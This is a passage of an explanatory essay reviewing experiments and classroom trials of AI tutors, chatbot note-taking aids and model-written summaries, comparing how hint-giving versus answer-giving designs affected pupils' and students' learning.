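Pupils with GPT Tutor did about as well in the exam as those without a chatbot. GPT Tutor used the same model as GPT Base but had a much longer prompt. For every practice problem, teachers at the school supplied one or more correct solutions, a list of common mistakes and advice on how to respond to them.

In one problem, the pupil has to find the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The prompt includes the answer (2x − 3y + 13 = 0), the four steps that lead to it, and a warning that a pupil may think the slope of the original line is 2 when it is 2/3. It also instructs the model to ask for the pupil's own work first, to start with as little help as possible, and never to give the full solution.

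This resembles grounded answering, because the model worked from a text that a teacher had written. But the trial can't show whether grounding caused the better exam result, because GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways. It had the solutions, and it withheld them from students. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed two more chatbots: one that had the solutions and gave them to students, and one that gave hints without having the solutions.

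The evidence on errors suggests that GPT Base's mistakes did little harm on the exam, so removing them probably helped less than withholding the answers did. The solutions in the prompt probably account for part of the very high practice scores, since they let the tutor reliably tell pupils whether their answers were right. Unlike this prompt, a textbook chapter seldom has a worked solution and a list of likely mistakes for the exact problem a student is stuck on.

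Even pupils who used the tutor did only as well as classmates who had practised with a textbook and notes, though they believed the tutor had made them do significantly better.

### A physics tutor with the lecturer's notes

Harvard researchers got a much better result with a similar design. In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), Gregory Kestin and colleagues compared students learning introductory physics at home with PS2 Pal, a tutor based on GPT-4, with students learning the same material by solving problems in groups in class. Liang, in *AI tutoring outperforms active learning*, gives the number of students as 194. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports that students learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time.

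The comparison was demanding. In Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course* (2024), Kelly Miller, one of the researchers, described the course as already "very, very well taught."

According to Liang, the researchers put full step-by-step solutions into the tutor's prompts to prevent fabrication, so it did not have to find its answers in a textbook. KQED reports that Kestin also gave it the feedback notes he had prepared for the class and told it to have students try a problem before it revealed the answer. As in the Turkish study, the model had both expert solutions and instructions on how to teach, so the result can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that a student would learn twice as much by uploading a chapter of her textbook.

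The researchers recommend such tutors for when students first seriously study difficult material, which would free class time for harder problems. After the experiment with planted errors, Li suggested keeping chatbots away from beginners at this stage. The two recommendations are compatible if giving the tutor a lecturer's solutions makes its errors rare. A general chatbot used at home doesn't have those solutions unless the student supplies them.

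### Reading with a chatbot or a notepad

Both of these tutors helped with problems. Kreijkes and colleagues studied pupils who were trying to understand a text, which is closer to the psychology student's situation. In spring and summer 2024, 405 pupils aged 14 and 15 at seven schools in England studied two history passages, one on apartheid and one on the Cuban Missile Crisis. The researchers had adapted the passages from OpenStax textbooks, shortening each to about 385 words. Pupils spent 10 to 15 minutes on each passage and took a test three days later.

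Each pupil studied two passages, one of them with a chatbot. For the other, about half took notes without the chatbot, and the rest took notes while using it. The table gives the average scores of the 344 pupils in the analysis.

| Test | Chatbot only | Notes only | Chatbot only | Chatbot and notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts stated in the text (out of 20) | 8.8 | 10.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Understanding (out of 12) | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
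| Free recall (out of 50) | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.2 |

The first two columns of scores are from one group of pupils and the last two from the other. Taking notes beat using the chatbot alone on all three measures, with effects of 0.44, 0.38 and 0.21. Taking notes as well as using the chatbot helped a little with facts and understanding, but not with free recall. Pupils spent about a minute longer when they took notes, but Kreijkes and colleagues found that the extra time did not explain the difference in scores.

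Despite the test results, 42% of the pupils who tried the chatbot and note-taking separately preferred the chatbot, while 27% preferred notes. They also rated the chatbot as more helpful for understanding and learning the text. Some of those who preferred notes said it was because the notes were their own work, which fits the test results.

The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated at the time. Its prompt, which the paper prints in a footnote, instructed it to help students understand "the following passage" by defining words, explaining concepts or summarising key points. The printed prompt does not include the passage, so it is unclear whether the model received the full text. It also does not instruct the model to keep to the text, and several pupils said they liked the chatbot because it supplied background. The chatbot was therefore an aid to reading a source, but it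 was not doing grounded answering in the strict sense.

The experiment also had no group that only read the passages. It shows that note-taking works better than this chatbot, but using the chatbot may still have been better than reading alone.

### Study guides made from the text

Klopukh did include people who only read. The researcher preregistered the experiment, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. In it, 273 psychology undergraduates at the University of Maryland read six passages of about 900 words and then had five more minutes with each. One group reread the passage. A second had the passage beside a study guide that GPT-4o had made from it, and a third had a version of the guide with blanks to fill in by choosing from four options.

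All three groups did about equally well on a multiple-choice test, both in recalling details and in connecting ideas. The evidence for no difference from rereading was about 6 to 1 for the plain guides and 11 to 1 for those with blanks. Inaccuracy can't explain why the guides did not help, because Klopukh had edited them to contain the information for nine of the 13 questions on each passage.

Students with blanks did better than students with the plain guide on questions about the words they had to fill in, but the evidence that they did better than students who reread the passages was weak. Students with blanks were also less overconfident about how well they understood the passages. Students enjoyed both kinds of guide more than rereading.

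Written summaries have done better elsewhere. *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review, describes an experiment with video lessons in which model-written summaries and mind maps both improved scores on an immediate test, compared with no summary. Klopukh's study was a harder test of its guides, because students in the comparison group also saw the material a second time. The psychology student has the same choice on the evening before an exam. She could spend five minutes on a generated summary of her chapter, or use that time to reread the chapter or, better, test herself on it.

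### Why summaries may leave shallower knowledge

Even a complete and correct summary can deprive readers of what they would have learned by working out how the sources fit together. Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun of the University of Pennsylvania tested this idea in *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025). In seven experiments with 10,462 people, participants learned about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, from ChatGPT or from ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

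Participants who had used the chatbot reported shallower knowledge and wrote less informative advice than those who had used web search. The difference remained in the experiments that gave both groups identical facts. In one experiment, 1,501 people who didn't know where the advice came from rated the advice written after chatbot use as less helpful and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025).

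*Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow*, in Science News Explores, describes another version of the experiment, in which about 800 people took part. It tested a form of ChatGPT that linked to its sources, much as a study tool links to a student's chapter. The results were the same, and only about one in four participants opened even one link. A student has little reason to read a cited source when the answer already seems complete.

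The researchers assessed the advice people wrote and how much they felt they had learned, but did not set an exam, so the results don't establish that students remember less from summaries. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* also points out that participants received the same payment however good their advice was. Someone with a statistics exam next week has more reason to open the links. In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois and colleagues (2026) gave people a memory test after a web search, and those who had a chatbot's help scored about the same as those who did not. Marois and colleagues attribute differences in learning mainly to how people interact with a tool, not to the tool itself.

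### Explaining a mistake or asking about it

The most direct comparison of written explanations with tutoring is a preregistered experiment in *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, November 2026). The participants were 400 American adults who could not yet turn a word problem about fencing into an equation. They practised on three problems and took a test immediately afterwards.

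In one problem, 500 feet of fencing encloses a rectangular yard with sides x and y, except for a 10-foot gate. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500. A participant in the paper's example wrote x + 2y = 500, as if the gate took up a whole side.

After each attempt, participants received one of four kinds of feedback. The first was only the correct equation. The second added a standard explanation and a diagram, and the third also included two or three sentences from Gemini 3.5 Flash explaining the participant's own mistake. In the fourth, the same model acted as a Socratic tutor, asking questions that led towards the answer. In the example, it asked what the total would be without a gate, and then whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant got the equation right on the fourth attempt.

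| Feedback | Score on problems like those practised | Time spent practising |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 6.8 minutes |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 6.8 minutes |
| Standard and personalised explanation | 42% | 7.3 minutes |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 13.3 minutes |

Participants who used the tutor scored about 9 points higher than those in the two explanation groups, an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. Personalised explanations did no better than standard ones, and neither kind reliably beat showing only the correct answer. Yet participants who received explanations or tutoring rated their feedback more helpful than those who saw only the answer.

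The tutor's advantage barely reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and it did not extend to two questions that went beyond the practised skills. Working with the tutor also took nearly twice as long, and the other participants might have caught up if they had spent the extra six minutes on more problems. Asher and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning.

Explanations can improve learning compared with no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people practised maths. Those who received worked solutions from ChatGPT improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those without help. Gains from human tutors' solutions did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's. Asher and colleagues ran a more demanding test, because even their weakest feedback let people compare their own equation with the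 right one.

The result on personalisation is discouraging for someone considering a generated textbook, because the personalised explanations addressed each person's mistake, which is more precise tailoring than swapping factory examples for sleep research. The sleep examples may still keep the psychology student reading, which a 20-minute experiment with paid participants can't measure.

### Longer trials, from Sierra Leone to Tennessee

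Trials in real courses show more of what happens when students use these tools for weeks or months. The recent trials all tested tutoring, and their results range from clear gains to a clear loss.

*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports gains in a study of 1,763 junior secondary pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, some classes used Guided Learning, a tutoring mode of Google's Gemini, in maths lessons that their teachers designed and led. Their scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the control group, which Google equates with more than a year of typical progress. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2%. Pupils who were already strong in maths gained most.

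The company was testing its own product, although the researchers had registered the trial in advance. Part of the gain may also have come from the new style of lesson, in which pupils worked in pairs at computers while the teacher moved among them. The trial had no comparison group that was taught this way without Gemini.

Philip Oreopoulos and Nathaniel Low spent two years testing Khanmigo, the tutor built into the Khan Academy website, in daily remedial maths sessions at 18 Tennessee middle schools. According to Asher and colleagues' summary of *One Click Away* (2026), standardised test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year. The gain is about 0.10 for Khan Academy without a language model, with the same amount of practice, and averages 0.32 for human tutors.

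Khanmigo gives hints and withholds answers, but the pupils had to ask for the hints. The median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days. Pupils used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes, and 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

Liu and colleagues, a different team from the one that checked its own assistant in Colorado, found the loss in a randomised trial of an AI tutor at a university in the United States, reported in 2026. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and had access to the course materials, so of all these tools it was the most like the psychology student's. In comparisons between sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and students' activity on the course website by 0.90. Most instructors had left the tutor in a mode that answered questions directly.

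The tutor's answers are unlikely to have caused this whole drop in grades, because only a minority of students used it. If a third of them did and nobody else was affected, the users' grades would have to have fallen by about 1.1 standard deviations, enough to move an average student into the bottom seventh of the class. Liu and colleagues suggest that introducing an official tutor encouraged students to use other AI tools. Across all courses, grades fell by 0.29 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The trial is a good reason not to assume that a tool is helpful because it has access to the right course materials, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

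### What could reconcile the results

The studies tested different things under similar names. Klopukh's guides, Melumad and Yun's summaries and the explanations in Asher and colleagues' experiment are all written text, so they best indicate what a student might gain from reading a generated chapter. Kestin's tutor, Khanmigo and the Sierra Leone lessons show what a model can do as a tutor, but a textbook written by the same model wouldn't necessarily produce the same gains. GPT Base and the chatbot in the English schools fall in between, since pupils could ask for anything and often wanted an answer or a summary.

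Whether the model gave hints or answers explains much of the difference in results among the tutoring studies. Students did worse with GPT Base and the university tutor, which gave answers readily, but not with GPT Tutor, which withheld them. Khanmigo also withheld answers but helped little, so hints are not enough if students seldom ask for them.

The effect in Sierra Leone may have depended on teachers, who built the tutor into their lessons. There, 69% of pupils met the target for using it, compared with about 5% for typical voluntary software. Asher and colleagues got a similar effect without a teacher by having the tutor step in after every mistake. A student working alone at home has neither arrangement, but she can imitate the second by attempting each exercise first, then pasting in her attempt and asking the model for a question that would help her find the mistake.

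Time on task explains less of the difference in learning than one might expect. Working with the Socratic tutor took longer, but Harvard students learned more in less time, and the extra minute of note-taking did not account for its benefit. How students used their time seems to matter more, and the quizzes in the Learn Your Way trial may be another example of this.

Finally, the studies differ in their tests. A gain is easiest to find on a test of similar problems given soon after practice, and Asher and colleagues found one only on that kind of test. Google's LearnLM team reported the same pattern in October 2026, after a ten-week trial at ten UK secondary schools. Pupils tutored by Gemini did better on follow-up questions than pupils given videos and expert-written hints, but the groups scored about the same on a standardised maths exam. One possible reason is that the tutored pupils worked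 more slowly and covered less material.
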